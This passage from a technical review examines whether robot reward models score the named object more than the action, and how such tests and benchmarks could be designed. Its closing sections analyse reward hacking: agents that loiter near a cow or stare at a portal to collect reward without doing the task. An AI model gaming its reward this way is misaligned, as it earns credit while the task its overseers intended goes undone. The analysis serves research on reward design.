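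Pretraining on video helped but didn't solve the problem. When Ahn and colleagues replaced CLIP with InternVideo2, accuracy on new pairs rose from 30.1% to 39.5%, but many of the wrong predictions were still pairs seen in training.

### Too few frames, or frames averaged together

C2C also produced nearly the same verb features for a video and its reversed version, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. Averaging over time could explain this, since it discards the order of the frames. When Ahn and colleagues replaced the average with a learned weighted sum, verb accuracy on new pairs barely changed, from 54.4% to 54.8%. This doesn't fully test the explanation, because a weighted sum can also discard the order of the frames. A design that keeps them in sequence might do better.

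The number of frames may also matter. Liang and colleagues train Robometer on eight frames per clip, and this fixed number prevents it from treating a video's length as a sign of quality. In a 20-second attempt, eight evenly spaced frames are almost three seconds apart, which is long enough for a gripper to close on a handle and slip off unseen. It is unclear how much adding frames would help. In Bagad and Zisserman's tests, accuracy on opposite actions rose with the number of frames up to about 16, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only a few points on CFG-Bench from a higher frame rate. Neither test measured whether a reward model depends less on objects when it receives more frames.

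### Demonstrations that nearly always succeed

Most large robot datasets consist of demonstrations, in which a person or a skilled policy performs the task correctly. Lee and colleagues took much of their data from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot, and gave every original episode the maximum score of 5. In such data, when the object named in the instruction is in view, the task is nearly always completed, as when a robot told to open a drawer opens it.

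A model trained only on successful demonstrations wouldn't learn to look for the object, because it could give every video a 5 and never be wrong. The object becomes useful once developers add mismatched instructions, as Robometer's did. If the video shows a drawer and the instruction mentions an egg, checking the object is enough to detect the mismatch. The verb matters only when the wrong instruction names the same object, as in the contrastive case. *CounterAlign* (2026) also turns successful demonstrations into examples of failure by changing the instruction, and it includes near-misses so that its reward model doesn't learn only from easy mismatches.

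Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the successful demonstrations together with RoboArena, a smaller set of real attempts that includes failures. Its scores were off by an average of 1.45 points on the five-point scale. The error fell to 0.85 when they added failures made from the demonstrations by changing the instruction or cutting the video short.

The original model, Qwen3-VL-4B, had an error of 1.03 before this training, so training on mostly successful data made it worse. Adding failures made little difference on the RoboArena part of the test, where the error was about 0.8 with or without them. Much of the rest of the test consists of failures made in the same way as the added training examples, which probably makes the benefit look larger than it would be on natural failures.

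Liang and colleagues found a similar effect with real failed attempts. They measured how much higher Robometer scored successful attempts than failed ones at the same task, in scenes that were not in its training data. Adding failed attempts to the training data raised the difference from 0.24 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, and from 0.22 to 0.46 in a simulated benchmark.

These experiments show that a lack of failures in the training data makes reward models give scores that are too high, but not that the scores are high because the right object is present. A model that gave high scores to everything would also have a large average error and a small difference between its scores for success and failure. Separating the two explanations would require changing the object and the action independently.

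Robot policies provide some indirect evidence. If each scene in the training data comes with only one instruction, a policy can infer the task from the scene and ignore the words. *CAST* (2025) pairs the same observation with several instructions, each with its own actions. Policies trained with these extra labels succeeded about twice as often in navigation and manipulation as equivalent policies trained without them.

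## How can one test which of the two a reward model scores?

The most direct test is to change the object and the action separately and compare how much the score falls each time. Few published tests of reward models do this. Many change something else, such as the order of the frames or the number of steps in the instruction, and a model can fail those tests without being biased towards objects.

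### Crossing the object with the action

Suppose the instruction is "open the drawer" and there are four videos. In two of them, the robot opens or closes a drawer. In the other two, it opens or closes a cupboard, and no drawer is in view. A reward model gives them these invented scores:

| Invented scores | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| **Right object** | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| **Wrong object** | 0.30 | 0.25 |

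The object effect is the average drop when the object changes and the action stays the same. The action effect is the average drop when the action changes and the object stays the same:

$$E_{\text{object}} = \frac{(0.80 - 0.30) + (0.70 - 0.25)}{2} = 0.475$$

$$E_{\text{action}} = \frac{(0.80 - 0.70) + (0.30 - 0.25)}{2} = 0.075$$

This model's score depends about six times as much on the object as on the action.

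Either number would be misleading without the other. A perfect judge would give 1 to the video of the drawer opening and 0 to the other three, so its object effect and action effect would both be 0.5. Here the object effect is close to that, at 0.475, but the action effect is only 0.075. A small action effect alone doesn't prove object bias, because a model that hardly responds to anything, and so gives all four videos about the same score, would have one too.

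A reward can be poor even when the object and the action have equal effects on the score. With scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, both effects are 0.3, but the model adds points for the object and the action separately, so closing the drawer still earns 0.5. One can detect this by checking whether the action affects the score more when the object is right. With a perfect reward model, changing the action lowers the score by 1 when the object is right and by 0 when it is wrong. In the invented table, it lowers the score by 0.10 and 0.05.

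Raw score differences are hard to compare between models, because one model's scores may range from 0 to 1 while another's fall in a narrow band. A common solution is to use the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose the numbers in the table are averages over many videos, and individual scores are normally distributed around them with a standard deviation of 0.1. The AUROC is then about 0.76 for failures with the wrong action and above 0.999 for failures with the wrong object.

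The choice of substitutes also affects the result, since replacing the cupboard with an egg would probably increase the object effect. Averaging over many combinations of verbs and objects helps. Ahn and colleagues built a balanced set of ten verbs and ten objects, although they used it to test action recognition, not rewards.

### Changing only the instruction

The easiest way to run a crossed test is to keep one video and change the instruction. One can score the video of the drawer opening against "open the drawer", "close the drawer", "open the cupboard" and "close the cupboard". The video is identical each time, so the lighting, the camera angle and the smoothness of the arm's movement can't explain a difference in score.

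*RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark for robot reward models, comes close to such a test. For each of 13 simulated tasks, the model scores one successful execution under the original instruction and four altered ones. It passes if its value rises more under the instruction that matches what the robot did. Each altered instruction is labelled by its main change (object, action, placement or constraint), so one labelled "action" may change more than the verb. With only 52 altered instructions in all, separate results for actions would also rest on few examples.

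The altered instructions in RoboReward are less suited to testing verbs and nouns separately. Lee and colleagues told a language model to write new instructions for which an existing video would deserve a score of 1, 2, 3 or 4. Their prompt gives a robot that handled a completely different object as an example of a 1, and reserves a 4 for missing a minor condition, such as keeping a cloth under the object. The score depends on how badly the video fails the new instruction, regardless of which words changed. Such a test may even favour a model that mostly checks the object, if the worst failures tend to involve a different one.

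*PerturBot* (2026) uses a cleaner verb swap to test robot policies. It has five pairs of simulated tasks, each pair involving the same object and starting position but a different action, such as pressing a stapler or moving it. Each trial sets up the scene as it was in training for one task but gives the instruction for the other, so only the verb indicates which task to do. In 100 trials, a policy with ordinary fine-tuning performed the task it had been trained on in that scene 52% of the time and the instructed task 36% of the time.

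The same task pairs would work for a reward model. One would record both operations and score each video under both instructions. Using both videos matters, because a model may prefer one sentence whatever the video shows. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it gives "press the stapler" 0.7 and "move the stapler" 0.5 on either video. A test that used only the pressing video would suggest that the model recognises pressing. With s(v, l) for the score of video v under instruction l, the following sum avoids this mistake:

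$$D = \left[s(v_{\text{press}}, l_{\text{press}}) - s(v_{\text{press}}, l_{\text{move}})\right] + \left[s(v_{\text{move}}, l_{\text{move}}) - s(v_{\text{move}}, l_{\text{press}})\right]$$

Here D is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. Any constant bonus for a particular sentence or video cancels out, leaving the effect of matching the verb to the action.

Noun swaps also need care, because the new noun may or may not name something in the scene. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) uses both kinds of swap on robot policies. In "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", one version replaces "ketchup" with the name of another object on the table, such as the milk. The other replaces every object name, including "basket", with random nouns from a list of 99. A reward model could pass the random version by checking only whether the named things are in view. The milk version is harder, because the milk and the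 ketchup are both visible and the model has to identify which one the robot picked up. Luo and colleagues used the harder kind of swap when they rescored drawer videos with the other drawer's name in the instruction.

All these comparisons need a control in which the words change but the task doesn't. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) keeps the video fixed, rewords the instruction, for example with synonyms or a different sentence structure, and measures how much the score varies. If harmless rewording moves a model's score by 0.1, an action effect of 0.075 means very little. Harmless synonyms are hard to find. The benchmark excludes "drop" as a substitute for "place" and "whisk" for "stir" because they change the movement, and "amber block" for "orange block" because it might refer to a different block.

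Some rewards also make it possible to examine the words one at a time. *TOPReward* (2026) tried a reward equal to the log probability that a generative VLM assigns to the whole instruction after the video:

$$r_t = \sum_i \log p(w_i \mid \text{video up to } t, \; w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

where the w's are the words, or parts of words, in the instruction. This worked less well than having the model judge whether the video completes the instruction. The suggested reason is that if the instruction is to peel an apple, the word "apple" gets a high probability as soon as an apple appears, whether or not anyone peels it. This is only a hypothesis, but the sum makes it easy to check. One could compare a video of an untouched apple with one of an apple being peeled, and see whether the probability of "peel" rises.

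### Changing only the video

Keeping the instruction fixed and changing the video is closer to reinforcement learning, where the task stays the same and the agent's behaviour varies. *Video-Language Critic* (2024), which presents a reward model trained on captioned robot videos, uses this kind of test because standard measures of matching videos with captions were little help in judging whether a model followed the progress of a task. A model can do part of that matching by recognising the objects alone.

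They instead compared a successful video with failed ones that began from the same starting position. The model passed if it scored the success above every failure. A model can't pass by checking which objects are present, because all the videos in a group show the same ones. But there were only 19 groups, so each one changes the pass rate by about five percentage points. The result also doesn't show whether a model that fails has overlooked a missed grasp or the wrong object. Sorting the failed videos into these two kinds would give the top row and the left column of the crossed table.

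Zhang and colleagues apply a similar idea within a single recording. They plot the reward for each frame of a video that shows contrasting actions, so the curve should rise during the instructed action and fall during the opposite one. They report that only their own model produced such curves. They also note that earlier work had mainly tested rewards on clips of a single action, where a score that merely rose over time would look correct. However, their evidence consists of example curves, which don't show how often a model behaves this way.

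Two real videos differ in more ways than testers intend. An arm that misses the handle may also move more slowly or block the camera's view of the handle. A simulator can hold most of these unintended differences constant, but with real recordings testers need many videos to average them out.

### Editing the frames

Researchers can also make a new video by editing an existing one. This takes little effort and keeps the scene the same, but none of the usual edits isolates the action completely.

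| Edit | What a still-high score suggests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Play the video backwards | The direction of movement has little influence | Wiping and shaking look much the same both ways |
| Shuffle the frames | The order of events has little influence | The result doesn't show any real action |
| Show only the first frame | The objects and their starting positions are enough | Progress models should score it near zero, but similarity scores have no natural zero |
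| Show only the last frame | The end state is enough | For many instructions it should be |
| Mask the named object | Something else in the scene is enough | Even a good model needs to see the object |

Reversing a video tests different things depending on how the reward model uses the frames. If the model averages their embeddings, reversal can't change the score. If it scores only the last frame, that frame is now the original first frame, so the test measures whether the model can distinguish the start state from the goal. Reversal tests the recognition of movement only if the model processes the frames in order.

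The first frame is the most useful still picture for detecting object bias, because it shows the objects before the robot has done anything to them. If the model expects a video, one can repeat that frame to make one. If this frozen video scores nearly as high as a successful attempt, the presence or arrangement of the objects accounts for most of the score.

Masking is hard to interpret on successful videos. Blacking out the drawer also hides its opening, so the score should fall whether the model scores the object or the action. Masking is more informative on failures. For the video of the shut drawer that scored 5 out of 5, hiding the handle in one copy and the arm in another would give some idea of which affected the score more.

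Edited videos may also be unlike anything in the training data. A reversed video of pouring shows liquid rising into a bottle, and a masked one shows a gripper closing on a black rectangle. A low score may then reflect only that the images are unfamiliar. A high score is less ambiguous, but it still shows how the model behaves on edited videos, not on the failures a real robot would produce.

### Reversed, negated and reordered examples

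Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) made the most extensive use of such edits on reward models in *Overcoming Reward Model Noise in Instruction-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a retitled version of *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. They tested encoder-based rewards in three games: Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft; *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari platform game; and a Minigrid maze in which the agent has to touch objects in a given order.

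One reward model, Pixl2R, uses CLIP and takes only the latest frame as input. The other, ELLM-, takes several frames. It uses either X-CLIP, a relative of CLIP pretrained on captioned videos, or CLIP with a recurrent network, which processes the frames in sequence. Because the games don't look like photographs, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on pairs of instructions and observations from expert play, with about 80,000 pairs for Crafter and Minigrid and about 300 handmade pairs for *Montezuma's Revenge*.

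The researchers wanted to demonstrate two weaknesses of cosine similarity. State entanglement means that the score follows the similarity of the words and misses what changed in the world. For example, "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share an action and a kind of object but lead to very different outcomes. Composition insensitivity means that the reward for an instruction with several steps may be high even when the agent skips a step or does the steps in the wrong order. The agent might pick up a tool but never fix the machine, or do maintenance before turning the machinery off.

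Neither term means object bias. In the pill example, the action is right and the object is wrong, so a model that confused the two sentences would be missing the difference in objects, which is the opposite error.

Huang and colleagues tested for these weaknesses by altering correctly matched pairs of videos and instructions in four ways. In the table, video 1 fulfils instruction 1 and video 2 fulfils instruction 2.

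| Test | Video | Instruction | How a model that recognises each action could still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Video 1 backwards | Instruction 1 | The action looks the same both ways |
| Negation | Video 1 | "Do not do" instruction 1 | It overlooks the "not" |
| Swapped order | Video 2, then video 1 | Instruction 1, then instruction 2 | It overlooks the order of the steps |
| Truncation | Video 1 only | Instruction 1, then instruction 2 | It gives credit for the completed step |

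Reversal and negation tested for state entanglement, and the other two tested for composition insensitivity. Huang and colleagues compared the altered pairs with correct pairs and with ordinary mismatches, where the video and the instruction came from different tasks. The models gave correct pairs higher scores than mismatches, as they should, but they also gave high scores to altered pairs in all three games. Negated instructions were a particular problem.

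The negation result is the weakest evidence of object bias. "Do not open the drawer" contains every word of "open the drawer", and Huang and colleagues point out that language models have trouble with negation in general. A reward model could therefore recognise opening and closing perfectly and still fail this test solely because it misinterprets the sentence.

The tests with two steps have a similar problem. A model that recognised both steps but ignored their order would fail the swapped version. This would be a serious fault in a safety procedure, but not a sign of object bias. A high score for a truncated video may not even be wrong, since progress scores are meant to give partial credit. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding partly completed sequences may sometimes help an agent explore. If one shortens the instruction instead of the video, the agent has done everything required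 and more, so a high score may be correct.

Reversing a clip is the test most relevant to actions. A reversed clip of the game character climbing down a ladder looks much like a clip of it climbing up. If the original and reversed clips both get a high score for "climb down the ladder", the model has not distinguished the direction of movement. But Pixl2R takes only one frame as input, so its result concerns states rather than movements.

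X-CLIP's high scores for altered pairs are also hard to interpret because it did poorly even on an ordinary test set, where nothing had been reversed or negated. Huang and colleagues counted scores above a threshold as matches and measured precision, the share of accepted pairs that were correct. X-CLIP's precision was 21% in Crafter and 17% in Minigrid, so about four in five of the pairs it accepted were wrong. The CLIP-based models did much better, with precision of about 98% in Crafter and 70 to 73% in Minigrid. The published F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of correct pairs accepted, are lower than these figures imply, so they are best treated as approximate.

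The experiment also has no noun swap to compare with the other changes. An ordinary mismatch can differ from the correct pair in both the object and the action, so a model could reject it for either reason. To measure object bias with the same clips, one would score each video against its own instruction, a version with only the verb changed, and a version with only the noun changed. For the ladder clip, the three instructions could be "climb down the ladder", "climb up the ladder" and "climb down the rope".

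## How often do robot reward models reward an action that did not happen?

In the broadest published test, three general-purpose models accepted about a sixth to a third of failed robot attempts as successes. That range is an estimate, because most benchmarks publish a single accuracy or error figure that combines accepted failures with rejected successes. An accepted failure may also be an attempt in which the robot acted on the wrong object or stopped too early, and published results rarely separate these cases from actions that never happened.

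### Scores from 1 to 5

RoboRewardBench, which Lee and colleagues built to test reward models, has 2,831 videos from 14 kinds of robot. Each comes with an instruction and a correct score on RoboReward's scale, from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (all requirements met). In between, a 2 means a small but insufficient change, a 3 means good progress with a major requirement or several requirements unmet, and a 4 means that one minor requirement is missing. The measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the correct one:

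$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat{r}_i - r_i|$$

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models. The table shows six of them, with the error on the RoboArena videos listed separately.

| Mean absolute error | Overall | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
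| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

An average error of 0.665 could mean that two thirds of the scores are off by one point, or that one attempt in six gets a 5 instead of a 1 and the rest are exactly right. A model with the second pattern would be much more dangerous as a reward, but both patterns give about the same average. A failure scored too high also counts the same as a success scored too low, so the false positive rate can't be calculated from the average.

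The overall figure is an equally weighted average over 23 datasets. RoboArena, where the failures come from real robot policies, has over a third of the videos but counts for only one twenty-third of the average. In the other datasets, the failures are successful demonstrations that were cut short or given a different instruction.

GPT-5 mini's second place probably overstates its ability. Lee and colleagues used it to check the scores of these artificial failures and threw out the ones it rejected. The people who then verified the test set saw its reasoning next to each score. On RoboArena, where human evaluators had provided the original scores, GPT-5 mini came fifth.

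Lee and colleagues examined three of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's errors more closely: the closed drawer it scored 5 out of 5, the open drawer it scored 2, and the toy monkey held above the towel. In all three cases, the model's description named the main objects correctly but got the end of the action wrong. For the open drawer, the description ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle. For the monkey, the model described the gripper lowering the toy onto the towel. One would expect these errors from a model that recognises objects better than actions, but they are three chosen examples from one model.

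Accuracy seems to matter for training. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues trained policies with reward models of varying accuracy and found a correlation of r = 0.83 between reward accuracy and policy success. The reward models were one VLM before fine-tuning and at several stages of it, so all kinds of error probably shrank together, and the result doesn't show which errors harm training most. The correlation also comes from the simulator, not from RoboRewardBench, though the better of two reward models on the benchmark also produced better policies on a real robot.

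### Success or failure

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests a simpler judgement, whether an attempt succeeded. It evaluates 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. Of these attempts, 1,176 were failures, and about three quarters of the failures happened naturally. It scores models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures and the share of successes that a model recognises, so guessing gives 0.5.

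The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77 across sources. Its scores ranged from 0.90 on one set of staged failures to 0.60 on a set of assembly tasks. No other model scored above 0.60 on the assembly tasks, where a few dozen pixels may determine whether a peg looks fully inserted in its hole.

Balanced accuracy doesn't reveal the false positive rate either, but Navasardyan and colleagues also published how much each pair of models' errors overlap, and this makes an estimate possible. One of the models, RoboFAC-7B, called nearly every attempt a failure, so its errors are almost exactly the 1,021 successes. Another model's overlap with RoboFAC-7B then shows how many successes that model rejected. If a model accepts a failures and rejects b successes, its overlap J and pooled balanced accuracy BA give two equations:

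$$J \approx \frac{b}{1021 + a}, \qquad \frac{a}{1176} + \frac{b}{1021} = 2(1 - \mathrm{BA})$$

For Gemini 3 Flash, J is 0.11 and BA is 0.74, so a is about 430 and b about 160. The same calculation for three other models gives the following estimates, which should be right to within a few points.

| Estimated from FailBench | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% | 16% |
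| GPT-4o | 32% | 34% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 15% | 33% |
| RoboReward 8B | 17% | 65% |

Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B have nearly the same balanced accuracy, but Gemini accepts more than twice as many failures, so they would behave quite differently as rewards for reinforcement learning.

Navasardyan and colleagues read some of Gemma's written reasoning and concluded that it tends to judge unclear cases as successes. In one case, its reasoning described an apple as clearly visible inside a bowl when the robot had dropped it on the way there. The examples are real errors, but the estimates also complicate this conclusion, because most of Gemma's errors seem to be successes that it classified as failures. A general bias towards success fits Gemini 3 Flash better.

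One source, REFLECT, contains only failures, so every acceptance there is a false positive. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 18 of the 30 staged failures in the main test and 13 in a later run. RoboReward 8B accepted all 30, even though it was strict overall. A model's false positive rate can evidently differ greatly from one set of videos to another.

RoboReward 8B came first on RoboRewardBench but averaged 0.62 on FailBench, below the 0.675 of the general model it was trained from. Even on 100 videos taken from RoboRewardBench, both models scored 0.71, compared with 0.86 for Gemini 3 Flash. Part of the explanation may be that this sample includes only videos with correct scores of 2, 3 and 5. It leaves out the 1s, which include many attempts with the wrong object. RoboReward 8B was also trained on the five-point scale, which helps more with matching exact scores than with separating success from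 failure.

### Newer models

The most recent general models with published results are GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) compared them with RoboJev-27B, a VLM fine-tuned to output the probability that an attempt succeeded. One test used 268 attempts on the SO-101, a robot arm that appears in RoboJev-27B's training data. The other used 459 attempts from labs and robots that are not in the training data.

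| Balanced accuracy (%) | Frames | SO-101 | Unseen labs and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 10 or more | 95.2 | 78.2 |
| RoboJev's base model | 10 or more | 88.1 | 79.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8 | 79.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9 | 73.9 |
| Robometer | Full video | 67.7 | 59.8 |

On the unseen robots, even the best models got about a fifth of the attempts wrong, averaged over successes and failures. Chen doesn't report false positives separately. FailBench uses different videos, so a direct comparison with its results can't show how much general models have improved.

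The four general models may also do better with more frames, since they saw only the start, the end and two frames in between. Earlier frames helped RoboJev, whose AUROC on the unseen robots fell from 0.890 to 0.776 when Chen gave it only the final frames.

Robometer's low figures are partly due to the cut-off. A score above 0.5 counted as a success for every model, and that cut-off may not suit Robometer's scale. Robometer's AUROC on the unseen robots, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, was 0.818, compared with 0.861 to 0.869 for the four general models.

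A third test used 200 robot videos that hobbyists and researchers had shared online. The person who labelled them couldn't tell whether the robot had succeeded in 65 of them, so Chen left those out. RoboJev and the four general models were right on 93 to 94% of the rest, but a reward model in use would also have to score the unclear videos.

### The same video with a different instruction

The rewording test in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* uses 2,390 cases built from RoboRewardBench videos and 21,673 reworded instructions. Three language models checked that each rewording kept the meaning. The score crossing rate is the share of cases in which one wording gets a 1 or 2 and another gets a 4 or 5.

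| Score crossing rate (%) | Synonyms | Action reworded as goal, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3 | 30.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1 | 16.4 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3.4 | 11.4 |

The second column covers rewordings such as replacing an instruction to open a drawer with a description of the drawer being open. These rates are high partly because each video has about nine wordings, and a single contradiction among them is enough for the video to count. An individual rewording of this kind reversed GPT-5.1's verdict on the original instruction 10.1% of the time.

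This test measures instability, not object bias. A model that responds only to the drawer could give the same score under every wording and pass, so a low crossing rate is not evidence that a model recognises the action.

Liang and colleagues instead changed the task. They took successful videos of randomly chosen tasks, scored each one against the instruction for every task, and arranged the scores in a matrix. The matching pairs lie on the diagonal, so a good model should give high scores there and low scores elsewhere. To summarise a matrix of n tasks, they calculated the share of each column's total that falls on the diagonal and averaged the shares:

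$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{R_{jj}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{ij}}$$

A model that gave every pair the same score would get 1/n. Robometer had the clearest diagonal of the models compared, which shows that it uses the instruction. But two random tasks usually involve different objects as well as different actions, so checking the object is often enough to tell them apart. The matrix would test action recognition much better if it included pairs like opening and closing the same drawer.

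### Rising scores and human rankings

Many studies of reward models use only successful videos. They check whether the score rises from frame to frame by calculating its correlation with time, called value-order correlation:

$$\mathrm{VOC} = \mathrm{corr}\big((r_1, \dots, r_T), (1, \dots, T)\big)$$

A reward model does well on the test when its score rises steadily, even if the score rises only because the gripper is getting closer to the named object. The test can't reveal this mistake because none of its videos show the robot approaching the drawer and failing to open it.

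Liang and colleagues' experiments show that this measure captures little about failures. They trained one version of Robometer only to predict progress and another with comparisons between attempts, including failed ones. The correlation with time was almost the same, at 0.93 and 0.94. But Kendall's τ, which measures how well a model ranks failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, rose from 0.31 to 0.64. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order rose from about 66% to 82%.

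*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three reward models with human evaluators, who had scored real RoboArena attempts from 0 to 100. The researchers took pairs of attempts at the same task with different human scores and counted how often each model ranked them in the same order as the evaluators did. The models were ReWiND, a small network trained on demonstrations; GVL, which prompts a general VLM, here GPT-5; and Robo-Dopamine, a fine-tuned VLM.

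Agreement was 0.72 to 0.77 for pick-and-place tasks, in the low to mid 0.6s for turning objects and pouring, and 0.52 to 0.62 for using tools. Guessing gives 0.5, so a reward model that is right on 52% of pairs gives a learning algorithm almost no information about which attempt was better.

This decline doesn't necessarily mean that the models overlook actions. In one example from Tian and colleagues' own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The robot moved the lid but knocked it into the bowl, and all three models still gave high rewards. In another example, a robot poured nuts from a cup and some landed outside the plate, but the scores from two of the models kept rising. In both cases, the robot used the right objects and performed roughly the right actions, but performed them badly. Human evaluators also considered safety and quality,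 so some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a good attempt.

### Wrong action, wrong object or unfinished attempt?

These errors can't be attributed to object bias without separate results for attempts with the wrong action, attempts with the wrong object and attempts that were merely unfinished, and none of the tests reports all three.

| Test | How the results are divided | Can the three errors be separated? |
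|---|---|---|
| RoboRewardBench | By dataset | No; changed instructions and shortened videos count together |
| FailBench | By source | Only roughly, where a source has mostly one kind of failure |
| RoboJev | By group of robots | No; all failures have the same label |
| RoboRMBench | By type of rewording | No; the task never changes |
| Robometer's matrix | By pair of tasks | No; the action and object usually change together, and every video is complete |
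| Tian and colleagues | By type of task | No; each attempt has one overall human score |

Gemini 3 Flash's scores on FailBench suggest that unfinished attempts can be easy or fairly hard to detect. The model scored 0.89 on PhAIL, one of FailBench's sources, where 61 of the 67 failures are attempts that ran out of time. It scored 0.72 on the RoboArena sample, where the failed attempts got about a quarter or half of the way through the task. The PhAIL score rests on only 13 successes.

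Navasardyan and colleagues also examined some of the models' errors by hand and found that the models usually detected when a robot handled the wrong object, but usually missed an empty grasp, a slip or a release in the wrong place. Object bias would produce this pattern, but so would poor perception of fine visual detail, since identifying which object moved takes much less detail than identifying whether a gripper is holding it. The researchers followed no fixed procedure, covered a small share of the errors and mostly examined one model, so the pattern is tentative and needs follow-up.

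Liang and colleagues report the opposite error, in which RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object. Object bias therefore can't fully explain false positives in current reward models.

FailBench already has the videos for a more direct comparison. One source has 25 failures labelled as the wrong object and 25 labelled as the wrong state or placement, and reporting the false positive rate for each group would require no new videos. With 25 videos per group, a measured rate of 20% would have a standard error of 8 percentage points, so only a large difference would be convincing. The models also receive only the first and last frames of these attempts, which is enough to check where an object ended up but not how it got there.

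## What do agents learn when the reward follows the object?

Agents trained on such a reward often learn to find the object but not to do what the instruction says with it. They may still succeed if reaching the object is the hard part of the task. The clearest evidence comes from Minecraft, where agents learned to milk cows but had trouble hunting them. Experiments in other games show that a VLM reward can be worse than none, but those reward models had several faults, so the results don't show how much of the harm came from object bias.

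### Why looking can pay better than acting

Suppose an agent in a game has the instruction "hunt a cow". The reward model gives it 0.4 on every step with a cow in view, whatever the agent is doing. Killing the cow earns a single bonus B and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, looking at the cow for ever is worth

$$0.4\left(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{0.4}{1 - 0.99} = 40$$

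An immediate kill is worth B, so it is only worthwhile if B is above 40. The agent could also look for a while and then kill the cow. Looking for k steps first is worth

$$40\left(1 - 0.99^k\right) + 0.99^k B = 40 + 0.99^k (B - 40)$$

If B is below 40, this total grows with every step of delay, so the best policy never attacks the cow. If B is above 40, any delay lowers the total. B has to be larger if the agent loses sight of the cow during the chase. With 20 unrewarded steps before the kill, B must be at least about 49.

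Loitering of this kind can occur without object bias. Any reward that is positive on every step can make it worthwhile to prolong the episode, an effect that *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls survival bias. The paper considers an idealised judge that recognises every action correctly, giving a reward R for each action an expert would take and 0 for anything else. At a discount factor of 0.99, a 50-step expert run would be worth 39.5R, while an agent that kept taking one rewarded step and then undoing it would collect R on every second step forever, for a total worth about 50R.

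A bonus of 100 would remove the incentive to loiter by making killing the cow the best choice, but the agent might still not learn to do it. The reward model gives 0.4 whether the cow is across the field or right in front of the agent, and whether the agent swings its sword or stands still. Because the reward doesn't rise as the agent gets closer to killing the cow, the agent has to kill one by chance before the bonus can affect its policy.

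### MineCLIP

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MINEDOJO*, built a reward model for Minecraft called MineCLIP. They started from CLIP and trained it further on 640,000 YouTube clips of the game, each paired with what the player was saying at the time. MineCLIP compares the agent's last 16 frames with the instruction and a set of other instructions, much as Baumli and colleagues did with single images. If P is the probability of the correct instruction and N is the number of instructions, the reward is

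$$r = \max\left(P - \frac{1}{N},\, 0\right)$$

Subtracting 1/N, the probability expected from guessing, means that an uninformative video earns nothing.

The other instructions can include some about the same animal, such as "hunt a sheep" when the task is "shear a sheep", but this doesn't help if the model recognises only the animal. Suppose there are four instructions, two about cows and two about sheep. When a cow is in view, the model gives "hunt a cow" and "milk a cow" a probability of 0.5 each, and an agent with either instruction earns 0.25 per step for looking at the cow. The comparison removes the reward for looking at a sheep, but not for looking at the cow without hunting or milking it.

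Fan and colleagues trained one agent on four animal tasks, with cows, sheep and pigs nearby. They compared MineCLIP, a reward written by hand from the simulator's data, and a success bonus alone. The agents in the first two columns also received the bonus.

| Success rate (%) | MineCLIP | Handwritten reward | Bonus only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 48.3 | 0.3 |
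| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 52.3 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 41.9 | 0.3 |

MineCLIP clearly helped, since agents almost never succeeded with the bonus alone. But they succeeded only a tenth as often at hunting sheep as at hunting cows, even though the two tasks take much the same actions. These averages come from three training runs that sometimes gave very different results, so differences between tasks may partly be luck.

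In tasks with stationary objects, such as finding a portal, Fan and colleagues found that an agent rewarded with the raw probability P could learn to stare at the object without moving closer and interacting with it. For these tasks, they instead rewarded the change in P from one step to the next, so that staring earned nothing. When they used this reward for the cow hunt, success fell from 83.5% to 0%. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) rewarded the agent only when the MineCLIP score reached a new maximum for the episode.

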